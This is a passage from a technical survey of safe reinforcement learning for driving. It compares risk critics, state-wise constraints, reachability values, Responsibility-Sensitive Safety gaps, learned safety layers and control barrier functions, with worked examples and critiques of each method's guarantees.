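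Some methods deliberately overestimate risk as a precaution. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two risk critics and use the higher estimate. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic to overestimate risk and prove an upper bound on the probability of failure at every training iteration. But *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) notes that such a critic overestimates risk only on average, so it can still underestimate the risk in a particular state. The same paper compared the safe states identified by learned critics with the true safe states of a simple system in which the controller sets the acceleration. The critic from Srinivasan and colleagues identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

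### When no action passes

Now suppose a lorry is approaching fast from behind. The task values stay the same, but the risks are 0.6 for merging ahead, 0.4 for merging behind and 0.2 for stopping.

| Rule | Choice | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 20 | Merge behind | 0.4 |
| Switching | Stop | 0.2 |
| Masking | No action left | – |
| Division by $\exp(5Q_{\text{risk}})$ | Merge behind | 0.4 |

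When every action exceeds the risk limit, only switching selects the least dangerous one. The weighted sum and the division still trade risk for progress, and a mask needs a separate rule. Drawing random actions until one meets the limit would never end. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* specifies a conservative fallback action, but what is conservative in most traffic may not be here. If the lorry were faster, braking could be the most dangerous of the three actions.

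This result can occur because the car is in a dead end, a state outside the feasible set. It can also occur because the critic is too pessimistic, for example because it assumes the car will follow a poor policy afterwards, in which case the car gives up a safe action. The estimates alone do not show which explanation is correct.

### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. In four of the simulated tasks, a point had to reach a goal without touching obstacles, and in one of these it had to navigate from camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of these a second arm moved through the workspace. The surgical robot had to move its tip past printed obstacles to within 2 mm of a target. None of the tasks involved driving, though SafeRL-Kit later tested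 the method in the driving simulator MetaDrive.

Each method's score was its successes divided by its violations during training, with 1 added to both. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and about 3 times higher on the robot. In *Learning to be Safe*, masking had also kept violations low during training, and the agent fell in only 1% of runs on one simulated walking task.

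A ratio of successes to violations doesn't show whether the policy stayed below ε. The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the γ and ε that suited it and then used the same values for the other methods, adjusting only the penalty weights separately. The robot results come from three runs per method.

Their record of whether the recovery policy was active when violations occurred is more useful for driving. In the maze it was active in 83% to 86% of violations, depending on the type of recovery policy, and in the lifting task without the moving arm in 95% to 98%. In those cases the critic had detected the danger, but too late or in a state from which the recovery policy could not escape. With the moving arm, the share fell to 55% for the direct recovery policy and 27% for the planning one. On the surgical robot it was zero, so the critic had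 missed the danger in every violation.

Of these tasks, the moving arm is the most like traffic, because the obstacle moves on its own. It is also the simulated task where the critic most often failed to trigger the recovery policy before a violation.

### Objective suppression on Safe Bench

Zhou and colleagues tested objective suppression on Safe Bench, a set of dangerous scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. They applied it to both policies of Recovery RL, so the resulting method combines division, a weighted risk term and switching. The policy earned reward for progress along its route, and a collision ended the drive.

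| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Out-of-lane violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Recovery RL with objective suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

Compared with plain Recovery RL, collisions fell by two-thirds and task reward by one-third, a loss that Zhou and colleagues call "small". Some of the safety gain may come from driving shorter distances, but collisions per unit of task reward also fell, by about half.

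The comparison is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because each method had three training runs and Recovery RL's results varied widely between them, with a standard deviation of 50 for reward and 0.16 for collisions. Zhou and colleagues also left out the pretraining on deliberate violations that Thananjeyan and colleagues had found so important, so their baseline was probably weaker than the original method. Even in the best result, the car collided in about one drive out of 13.

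A second experiment showed that a single recovery policy can struggle with two kinds of danger. A simulated four-legged robot had to avoid moving obstacles without collapsing. It ignored obstacles when the recovery policy gave too much weight to staying upright, and tended to collapse in front of them when the policy gave too little. Objective suppression with κ = 3 reduced collisions by a third and reward by 5%. Setting κ = 1 reduced collisions further but caused more collapses, so a larger κ does not reliably mean more caution. A driving policy faces a similar conflict when braking hard avoids the car in front but risks a collision from behind.

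On recorded driving data covering thousands of miles, a variant of objective suppression reduced the collision rate by only 2% compared with Recovery RL, but it reduced harsh braking by 38%.

### From an exact critic to a learned one

Suppose the risk critic is exact, uses $\gamma=1$, and evaluates the combined policy that drives the car. If the first action has a risk of at most ε, the probability of any violation during the drive is also at most ε, which is the probability limit from the first section. Switching and masking can enforce this limit as long as they find an action that meets it. The weighted sum and the division cannot, because they let more return compensate for more risk at any level of risk.

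An exact critic guarantees much less when risk is discounted. A risk value of at most ε limits the probability of a violation within the next $n$ steps to $\varepsilon/\gamma^n$. For ε = 0.1 and $\gamma=0.9$, at 10 steps per second, that limit is 29% over one second and 82% over two. Beyond about 2.2 seconds, it exceeds 100%.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger result for deterministic environments, assuming that every dead end leads to a failure within $H$ steps. An exact critic for the best possible recovery policy then assigns zero to every safe state and at least $\gamma^H$ to any action that enters a dead end. Setting $\varepsilon=\gamma^H$ therefore keeps the car out of dead ends, and it never crashes. If a dead end can last three seconds, $\gamma=0.9$ requires a threshold of about 0.04. But in traffic, another driver's unpredictable reaction can give a sensible action a risk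 above zero, so zero risk no longer cleanly separates safe actions from those that enter dead ends. DEA-RRL's policies still had violations in all five test environments.

A learned critic weakens all of these guarantees. If its error were at most $e$ for every state and action, the probability limit would rise from ε to ε + $e$. Training doesn't provide such a bound, because it minimizes the average error over stored transitions. A critic with an average error of 0.001 could be exact in 99.9% of cases and assign zero risk in the other 0.1%, where a crash is inevitable.

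## Limits that must hold in every state

A state-wise constraint applies the safety condition to each state separately, so safe drives elsewhere cannot offset crashes at dense left turns, as they can under an expected-cost budget. Some training methods give every state its own multiplier, while others estimate or limit the worst moment of a drive. In practice, all these methods loosen the condition to make it learnable, and no method can guarantee from data alone that the condition holds during training.

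### The same budget on average and on every drive

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares an average limit with a strict one in a very small decision problem. At each step, the agent can continue, which earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, or stop, which ends the episode. Suppose the limit on damage is 5.

If the limit has to hold in every episode, the best policy continues five times and then stops, so the damage is always 5. If only the expected damage has to stay within 5, the agent can instead continue with probability 5/6 at every step. The expected damage and return are again 5, but one in six episodes causes no damage, one in three causes more than 5, and about one in 38 causes at least 20.

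Continuing exactly five times also satisfies the expected-cost limit, so the limit doesn't force this variation. But standard algorithms look for a policy that depends only on the current state, and here the state stays the same until the episode ends. The only such policy that never exceeds the limit stops immediately and earns nothing. To do better, the agent has to track the damage it has already caused. Castellano and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state, as in the per-drive limits of the first section.

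They then calculate the smallest budget $k^*(s,a)$ with which the agent can safely take action $a$ in state $s$:

$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'\text{ possible}}\Big[D(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big].$$

$D$ is 1 if the transition to $s'$ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every next state that can occur, however unlikely. An action is allowed only if $k^*$ is no larger than the remaining budget. With a budget of zero, the only allowed actions are those after which the agent can avoid damage forever.

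The formula contains no probabilities, so a complete list of possible transitions is enough to solve it. Castellano and colleagues compile this list by sampling each state-action pair many times. If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\mu$, the number of samples per pair that finds them all with probability $1-\delta$ is

$$N=\frac{1}{\mu}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|}{\delta},$$

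where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. This is easier than estimating the probabilities accurately, but $N$ still grows like $1/\mu$. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and a transition that occurs once in a million attempts, 99% confidence requires 21 million samples of every pair.

Ignoring probabilities also makes the limit hard to apply in traffic. If an oncoming driver could swerve into the car at any moment, every action that keeps the car on the road needs a budget of at least 1, so a budget of zero leaves no action available. A designer who wants a budget of zero has to assume that some behaviour of other drivers is impossible.

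### Legal now, impossible to keep

Suppose a rule requires a gap of at least 2 metres to a stationary vehicle ahead. A car travelling at 15 m/s with a gap of 12 metres obeys the rule with 10 metres to spare. But even if it brakes hard, at 7.6 m/s², it needs 14.8 metres to stop. If braking is its only option, it will violate the rule under any policy.

For a gap $g$, a speed $v$ and a maximum braking rate $b$, the car can keep to the rule only if

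$$g-\frac{v^2}{2b}\ge 2.$$

The states that satisfy this inequality are the feasible set of a car that can only brake, and a car that can also steer has a larger feasible set. On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the tyres can accelerate the car at up to about 2.9 m/s² in any direction. The table compares the distance needed to stop with the distance covered while the car moves 3 metres sideways. The distances exclude reaction time and straightening up after the sideways move.

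| Speed | Stop on a dry road | Stop on a slippery road | Move 3 m sideways on a slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7 m | 17 m | 14 m |
| 12 m/s | 9 m | 24 m | 17 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m | 38 m | 21 m |

A car at 15 m/s on the slippery road cannot brake in time for an obstacle 30 metres ahead, but it may be able to swerve around it. If it can, the state is feasible, even though a policy that only brakes will crash. State-wise training has to correct such a policy, but it cannot help in a state from which every action leads to a violation.

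### A multiplier for each state

A single multiplier puts the same price on cost in every state. Feasible Actor-Critic, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces it with a neural network $\lambda_w(s)$ that outputs a separate price for each state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give its objective in the form

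$$J(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_s\big[\lambda_w(s)\,(V_{\text{risk}}(s)-d)\big],$$

where $V_{\text{risk}}(s)$ is the expected cost return from state $s$. The policy maximizes this objective, and the network's parameters $w$ move in the direction that raises λ where the expected cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it elsewhere.

The policy in the earlier example crashes at every dense left turn, but its cost averaged over all drives equals the budget, $d=0.1$, so a single multiplier would not change. The state-dependent multiplier $\lambda_w$ rises at the dense intersection, where the expected cost of 1 exceeds the budget by 0.9, and falls on quiet roads.

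The network is unstable partly because, like a single multiplier, it lags behind the cost and overshoots. It also spreads each correction to similar states. Suppose the cost at an intersection is 0.2 above its limit in dense traffic and 0.1 below it in light traffic, and 90% of any change in one multiplier carries over to the other. The multiplier for dense traffic then changes in proportion to 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11, and the one for light traffic in proportion to −0.1 + 0.18 = 0.08. The multiplier for light traffic therefore rises even though the policy is already safe there.

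Once the policy has learned to avoid a hazard, the training data contain fewer states near it, and updates for other states can overwrite the high multiplier that kept the policy away. The policy then returns to the hazard, and the cycle repeats.

Infeasible states add to the problem because no policy can bring their cost below $d$. The update therefore keeps raising their multipliers, which can lead the network to raise the multipliers of nearby feasible states somewhat too.

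### Stabilizing the multiplier network

The Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network (ALaM) changes how both the policy and the multiplier learn. For the policy, it adds a penalty on the squared excess cost, with weight $\rho$. If $F(s)=V_{\text{risk}}(s)-d$ is the excess, the effective price of cost in state $s$ becomes

$$\max\big(0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\big).$$

With λ = 2, ρ = 5 and an excess of 0.2, the penalty weight rises to 3 before the multiplier network changes. The added term, ρ times the excess, does in each state what the proportional term of a PID controller does for a single multiplier. During training, ρ grows by 1% whenever violations are too large, up to a maximum of 5.

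ALaM calculates the value that $\lambda(s)$ should have after the update, using the same expression as the effective price, and trains the multiplier network to reproduce it. The first training step is nearly the same as an ordinary multiplier update, and the advantage comes from taking further steps towards the same target. In the intersection example, with ρ = 1, a network that fully fits its targets raises the multiplier by 0.2 in dense traffic and lowers it by 0.1 in light traffic. ALaM approximates this result because it takes only five small steps each time.

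Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove, under demanding assumptions, that the multipliers converge and that the policies approach an optimal one. They assume that transitions are deterministic, that each round finds the best policy exactly, and that the network can represent any multiplier function. They also assume that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex, which would not normally hold for a neural network policy in traffic.

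The proof also assumes that a finite optimal multiplier exists, which can fail when the limit is zero. Suppose a policy is a single number $x$, with return $x$ and cost $x^2$. The best policy with zero cost is $x=0$, but maximizing $x-\lambda x^2$ gives $x=1/(2\lambda)$, which is above zero for every finite $\lambda$. The multiplier then grows without bound, although the policy does approach $x=0$. A tolerance above zero avoids this problem, and the experiments use 0.1. In traffic, where outcomes are partly random, that tolerance could still allow a 10% chance of an immediate crash in a given state.

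The experiments cover eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs per task. The tasks use simulated robots, and none involves driving. Feasible Actor-Critic, rebuilt on soft actor-critic for the comparison, oscillated strongly. ALaM was much steadier and had the best overall balance of return and cost among the eight algorithms. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ALaM's regression step with the ordinary multiplier update, the oscillations increased. These results are averages of cost per episode, so they show that training became more stable but not that the limit held in every state.

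The learned multipliers also partly mapped the feasible set. As the robot's speed rose, they increased around obstacles, where it would need more room to brake. They decreased inside the obstacles, because a faster robot leaves sooner and accumulates fewer unsafe steps. For a car, measuring danger by a sum of costs over time would therefore make a fast collision look less serious than a slow one.

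### The worst future margin

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability measures danger by the worst moment instead. Let $m(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, which is positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. In the braking example, $m$ is the gap minus 2 metres. The reachability value is the lowest future margin under the policy that keeps it as high as possible:

$$R(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,m(s_t).$$

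At 15 m/s on the dry road, a gap of 20 metres gives $R=20-14.8-2=3.2$ metres, and a gap of 12 metres gives $R=-4.8$ metres. The feasible set consists of the states with $R\ge0$. If other drivers or the road surface are uncertain, the calculation uses the worst disturbance within specified bounds.

The worst margin shows how narrow a near miss was, which a discounted sum of binary costs does not. Under this measure, a long safe stretch cannot offset a violation, and a collision does not count as less serious because it ends sooner.

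The value has a recursion like that of an ordinary critic, with a minimum in place of a sum:

$$R(s)=\min\big(m(s),\;\max_a R(s')\big).$$

To make learning converge reliably, researchers commonly use a discounted version:

$$R_\gamma(s)=(1-\gamma)\,m(s)+\gamma\min\big(m(s),\;\max_a R_\gamma(s')\big).$$

Discounting can again hide distant danger. Suppose the margin is 1 for the next $n$ steps and −1 at every step after that, whatever the car does. The true value is −1 from the start, but the discounted value is $1-2\gamma^n$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted value is positive if the violation is at least 69 steps away, so an infeasible state looks safe.

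### Emergency avoidance on a slippery road

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) learned such a value from recordings of a production car. Five professional test drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle. The safety margin combined the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still cause a skid. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, the learned unsafe region grew mainly lengthwise as speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, which is consistent with the stopping distances in the table.

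The policy controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed. In training, Jiang and colleagues turned a negative reachability value into a cost between 0 and 1 and limited the expected discounted sum of these costs to 1, using a single multiplier with PID control. Reachability improved the cost signal, but the constraint applied to an average and did not require the value to stay positive in every state. A policy could therefore spend one step at full cost outside the learned safe set in every run and still meet the limit.

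They compared three versions over ten random seeds in simulation:

| Training method | Without collision | Reached the target | Lowest learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability cost, PID multiplier | 100% | 100% | 0.019 |
| Cost from the current margin only, PID multiplier | 100% | 70% | 0.001 |
| Reachability cost, ordinary multiplier | 100% | 90% | 0.017 |

Positive margins mean safe here, the opposite of the paper's convention. Since no version collided, the experiment cannot show that reachability prevents crashes. Reachability did help the car return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. The difference between 90% and 100% could easily be chance with so few seeds. The comparison of margins also favours the reachability versions, because the learned function that measures the margins also supplied their training cost.

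Jiang and colleagues then tested the policy on the real car at about 15 m/s on a low-friction surface, with electronic stability control switched off. It steered around the stationary obstacle with a peak steering angle of 5 degrees, compared with 11 for a conventional planner and controller. The car's peak rotation rate was 15.5 degrees per second, compared with 32.1. The paper presents this as one comparison case and does not give the number of runs. The results show that the policy worked on a physical vehicle, but not how often it would fail.

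### Limiting the worst moment of a drive

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (SCPO; Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses the cost at the worst moment, but limits it directly during training. It adds the highest cost so far to the state and counts only increases above it. If the costs on a drive are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to 0.5, the highest cost of the drive. Because the maximum is now a sum, the same kind of proof used for CPO can bound how far each policy update overshoots the limit.

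SCPO constrains the expected maximum cost of a drive to be at most $w$. With a binary cost, the maximum is 1 if the drive has any violation and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of any violation. SCPO therefore enforces the probability limit from the first section without the correction for discounting.

Zhao and colleagues prove that every update keeps the expected maximum within $w$ if the algorithm solves its update problem exactly. To allow for the difference between the old and new policies, the update has to reserve a safety allowance of

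$$2(H+1)\,\varepsilon_D\sqrt{\delta_{KL}/2},$$

where $H$ is the length of the drive in steps, $\delta_{KL}$ is the size of the update, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the largest expected advantage for the cost increases. With $H=1000$, $\delta_{KL}=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_D=1$, the allowance is 142, although the expected maximum of a binary cost can never exceed 1. On one simulated navigation task, the bound was only about 0.001 above the true value after the start of training, so actual advantages can be far smaller than this worst case.

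With a cost limit of zero, SCPO brought costs close to zero on several simulated robots, including four-legged and two-legged walkers, while the other methods did not. On a humanoid it had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several baselines, because it took long detours around hazards. A cautious car could have the same problem if a slower turn exposes it to oncoming traffic for longer.

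Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible after training. Its successor, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, also considers how much the maximum cost varies between drives. It requires

$$E+kV\le w,$$

where $E$ is the mean of the maximum cost, $V$ is its variance, and the designer chooses $k$. If the variance is at least $\psi$ for every policy, the maximum cost of a drive stays within $w$ with a probability of at least

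$$1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1}.$$

A large enough $k$ brings this probability as close to 1 as the designer wants, but never to exactly 1. The required $k$ depends on $\psi$, which nobody knows in advance. With $k=10$, the guaranteed probability is 91% if $\psi=0.1$ but only 9% if $\psi=0.001$. A car that never moves and never collides has a variance of zero, so if the algorithm can choose that policy, $\psi$ is zero and so is the guaranteed probability. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would avoid this problem, because Cantelli's inequality then guarantees a probability of at least $1-1/(k^2+1)$ for any distribution with a finite variance.

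The result is still useful because it limits individual drives, not just their average, and doesn't require a model of how the vehicle and traffic move. But it applies to the true mean and variance, which training can only estimate.

In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues didn't use reachability values because a learned reachability value can be wrong, and they knew of no method based on such values that had a bound on the error.

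### What must be known in advance

Both papers on state-wise policy optimization treat strict safety during training as impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics (how actions change the state). An example with two identical-looking roads is enough to prove this.

A car with no driving experience approaches an obstacle that it can avoid only by braking or swerving. On road A, braking works, but swerving causes a crash because the next lane is icy. On road B, the ice is in the car's own lane, so only swerving works. The car cannot tell the roads apart, so it brakes with the same probability $q$ on both. It crashes with probability at least $1-q$ on road A and at least $q$ on road B. One of these probabilities is at least 50%, whatever the learning algorithm does.

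Data from other roads help only if the designer assumes that they are relevant to this one, and that assumption is itself prior knowledge. A learner could stay safe by repeating an action known to be safe, but it would need to know that action from the start.

Several kinds of knowledge are enough if the car starts in a feasible state:

- **Equations of motion with reliable bounds.** If the designer knows the worst possible friction, braking delay and behaviour of other road users, a program can calculate from which states the car can stay safe. Control barrier functions use such equations to check individual actions.
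- **An accurate simulator.** The program can test an action against every possible outcome before the car executes it. It doesn't need the equations inside the simulator, but it does need a safe continuation after each action.
- **A known safe action and a bound on change.** Suppose braking at 6 m/s² leaves a margin of 2 metres, and changing the braking rate by 1 m/s² changes the margin by at most 4 metres. Braking at 5.5 m/s² is then also safe. The learner can explore outwards from the known action in this manner.
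- **A complete list of possible transitions.** In a problem with finitely many states and actions, this is enough for Castellano and colleagues' minimal budget, even without probabilities.

A learned model of the dynamics is enough to guarantee a limit in every state only if the model's error has a known bound. For an unprotected left turn, the bound has to cover oncoming drivers as well as the car. If it holds only when they accelerate at 3 m/s² or less, the guarantee no longer applies when one of them accelerates harder. Training the model also requires data, which the car has to collect safely or in a simulator.

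## Checks on actions outside the learned policy

A separate program can check a policy's actions even if the policy has never learned the safety limit. In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed keeping hard constraints outside learning in this way, because huge crash penalties make training noisy.

Such a check applies at every step of every drive, not just on average. But the program needs an accurate model of how the car moves, correct information about the traffic and a bound on what other drivers may do. At least one available action must also pass the check.

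### Learned desires and a constrained planner

The learned part of the 2016 design turns the traffic situation into "desires", which are a target speed, a lateral position in half-lane steps, and a label for each nearby vehicle (give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of its path). A planner with no learned parts then looks for the trajectory that best fits these desires. In the paper's merging example, a trajectory has ten points, one every 0.1 seconds.

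The planner treats the labels as preferences. If the label is "give way", the car should reach the point where the two paths cross at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. A trajectory that arrives 0.2 seconds after it is penalized but remains available. Separate hard constraints make the planner reject any trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time. A bad label can therefore make the car hesitate or annoy other drivers, but it cannot override a hard constraint.

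This protection depends on the predictions and covers only one second. At 16 m/s, the speed in the merging example, a car braking at 7.6 m/s² needs 2.1 seconds and 17 metres to stop. A one-second trajectory can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end in a state where a crash is inevitable. To prevent this, the planner would also need a constraint on the trajectory's final state.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the design on a double merge, where cars arrive from both sides and some have to cross over. They used proprietary software and describe the result as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

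### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines states from which a car can always respond safely. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that the car never causes an accident. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a highway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

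The simplest case is two cars in one lane, with the rear car at speed $v_r$ and the front car at speed $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its maximum rate $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, which is lower than $b_{\max}$.

If the two cars ever have the same speed, the rear car is the faster one from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. To avoid a collision, the initial gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

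$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s². The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops within 25 metres, so the required gap is about 43 metres. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* compares the formula with the two-second rule for human drivers, which gives 40 metres here.

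When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car following this rule never hits the front car. Every dangerous period begins with a gap of exactly $d_{\min}$, which is enough to stop, and ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, so the same argument applies to the next period. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and a similar one for cars approaching each other in the same lane.

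The proof holds only if the assumed braking rates are correct, and the required gap is sensitive to them:

| Assumption changed from the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Rear car can brake at 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| Rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 101 m |

If the designer assumes the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and it brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 6 m/s. A perception error that overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s also makes the calculated gap too short, by 5 metres.

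Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine how the condition of the vehicle, the shape of the road and the environment complicate the calculation. They conclude that allowing for the worst case may restrict the car much more, and that in some situations no guarantee is possible. In the last row of the table, for example, a car that has to allow for ice under its own wheels but not under the car ahead needs more than twice the original gap.

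### The learned safety layer

RSS relies on a formula that a designer has worked out in advance. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the check from data instead. They define a safety signal $\bar c(s)$, such as closeness to an obstacle, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. A neural network $g(s)$ estimates how strongly each component of the action changes the signal in one step:

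$$\bar c(s_{t+1})\approx \bar c(s_t)+g(s_t)^{\top}a_t .$$

The safety layer replaces the policy's action $a$ with the closest action whose predicted signal is within the limit. Since the prediction is linear in the action, this is a projection onto a plane and has a closed form:

$$a^*=a-\lambda^* g(s),\qquad \lambda^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\bar c(s)+g(s)^{\top}a-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right).$$

Suppose the signal is the required clearance to a car diagonally ahead minus the actual clearance. It is now −0.3 metres and must not exceed 0. Each unit of acceleration raises it by 0.2 metres, and each unit of steering towards that car raises it by 0.1. The policy proposes 2 units of acceleration and 1 of steering, which would bring the signal to 0.2. The formula gives λ* = 0.2/0.05 = 4, which reduces acceleration to 1.2 units and steering to 0.6, so the predicted signal is 0.

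Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay away from walls. They first trained $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the layer prevented every violation in all ten runs of each task. When they instead penalized the agent for coming within a set distance of the walls, violations still occurred at every distance they tried.

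The layer worked partly because the limit was set 0.05 from the walls, in a corridor of width 1, so corrections began before the spaceship was in danger. This margin was probably necessary, because the linear model has no term for changes that happen without an action. If a car coasts towards a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, the model predicts a constant gap, but the gap shrinks by 1.5 metres every 0.1 seconds.

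A model trained on episodes that each repeated one random action made more accurate predictions than one trained with a new random action at every step, but the safety layer built on it performed worse. Like a risk critic, a model with a low average error can still make large errors for particular actions.

Another problem is that acceleration takes time to change distance. Over 0.1 seconds, braking 1 m/s² harder increases the gap by only half a centimetre. If the gap is about to be 10 centimetres too small, the formula requires an extra 20 m/s² of braking, which ordinary tyres cannot deliver, so a useful check has to intervene earlier.

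### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the check intervene earlier by limiting how quickly a safety margin can shrink. Let $h(s)$ be the margin, positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In discrete time, the action has to satisfy

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\beta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\beta\le1 .$$

With a margin of 10 metres and β = 0.1, at least 9 metres must remain after one step and 8.1 after two. A car that starts with a non-negative margin and always satisfies the condition never leaves the safe set. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. But $h$ is a barrier function only if every safe state has at least one permitted action.

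The condition can't help choose an action when $h$ is a distance and the action is an acceleration. In a common discrete model, the next position depends on the current speed. The acceleration changes the next speed, so it first affects the position two steps ahead, as *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) describes. The next margin is therefore the same for every action, so the condition accepts all of them or rejects all of them. Control engineers say that the margin has relative degree two.

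*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) introduced a higher-order version for such cases. In discrete time, it defines a second margin,

$$\psi(s_t)=h(s_{t+1})-(1-\beta_1)\,h(s_t),$$

which depends only on the current state, and requires $\psi(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\beta_2)\,\psi(s_t)$. The current acceleration does affect $\psi(s_{t+1})$. Safety now requires the car to start with both margins non-negative, because the guarantee covers only states where both conditions hold, as *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) points out.

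For a stationary obstacle and steps of length $\Delta t$, the second margin is $\psi=\beta_1h-v\,\Delta t$. Keeping it non-negative means driving no faster than $\beta_1h/\Delta t$, a speed limit that falls as the car gets closer. A car exactly at this limit has to brake at a rate of at least $\beta_1v/\Delta t$. For a car at 15 m/s with ten steps per second:

| $\beta_1$ | Smallest accepted margin | Braking needed there |
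|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 15 m | 15 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 7.5 m | 30 m/s² |

With brakes that reach 7.6 m/s², only the first setting always leaves the car an action that passes the filter. But it requires a margin of 30 metres, about twice the 14.8 metres needed to stop. The two larger values allow states in which the filter will require harder braking than the car can manage.

Including the stopping distance in $h$ can avoid some of this excess caution, because $h$ then depends on speed and responds to acceleration one step earlier. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) does this for highway driving and uses higher-order barriers for lateral position. To simplify the calculation, the paper assumes zero reaction time and equal braking for both cars. The required gap between two cars at the same speed is then zero,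 compared with 43 metres in the RSS example. Both safety proofs may be correct, but they hold under very different assumptions about reaction time and braking.

Errors in the model of the car can also invalidate the condition, so some methods, including that of Li and colleagues, adjust the barrier for uncertainty.

### When no action passes

In a single lane, RSS always has a solution. Each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out any duty to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching fast from behind, because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the vehicle in front.

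Wang does require a safe distance from the vehicle behind, so this conflict can arise, for example after an illegal cut-in. The filter then requires the car only to avoid a collision with the rear vehicle, not to keep a safe distance from it. It also allows the car more than one 0.04-second step to restore a safe distance it has lost. With these changes, the filter can usually find an action again, but the original guarantee no longer applies.

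The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues has no such fallback. Its closed form assumes that a solution exists and that at most one constraint is active at a time. If a car is too close to both the vehicle in front and the one behind, the formula corrects only for the constraint with the larger multiplier and may make the other violation worse.

### Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control

Model predictive control plans a trajectory, executes only the first action and then plans again. Many planners save time by replacing the curved collision constraints with straight-line approximations around the previous plan. This tends to keep the new plan close to the old one. For example, a planner that has been following a slow lorry may keep refining that plan and never find that overtaking is better.

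*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned policy to suggest a different starting point to the planner. At each step, the planner simulates the policy over the planning horizon and builds its approximation around the resulting trajectory. The planner can still depart from that trajectory, and its solution determines what the car does.

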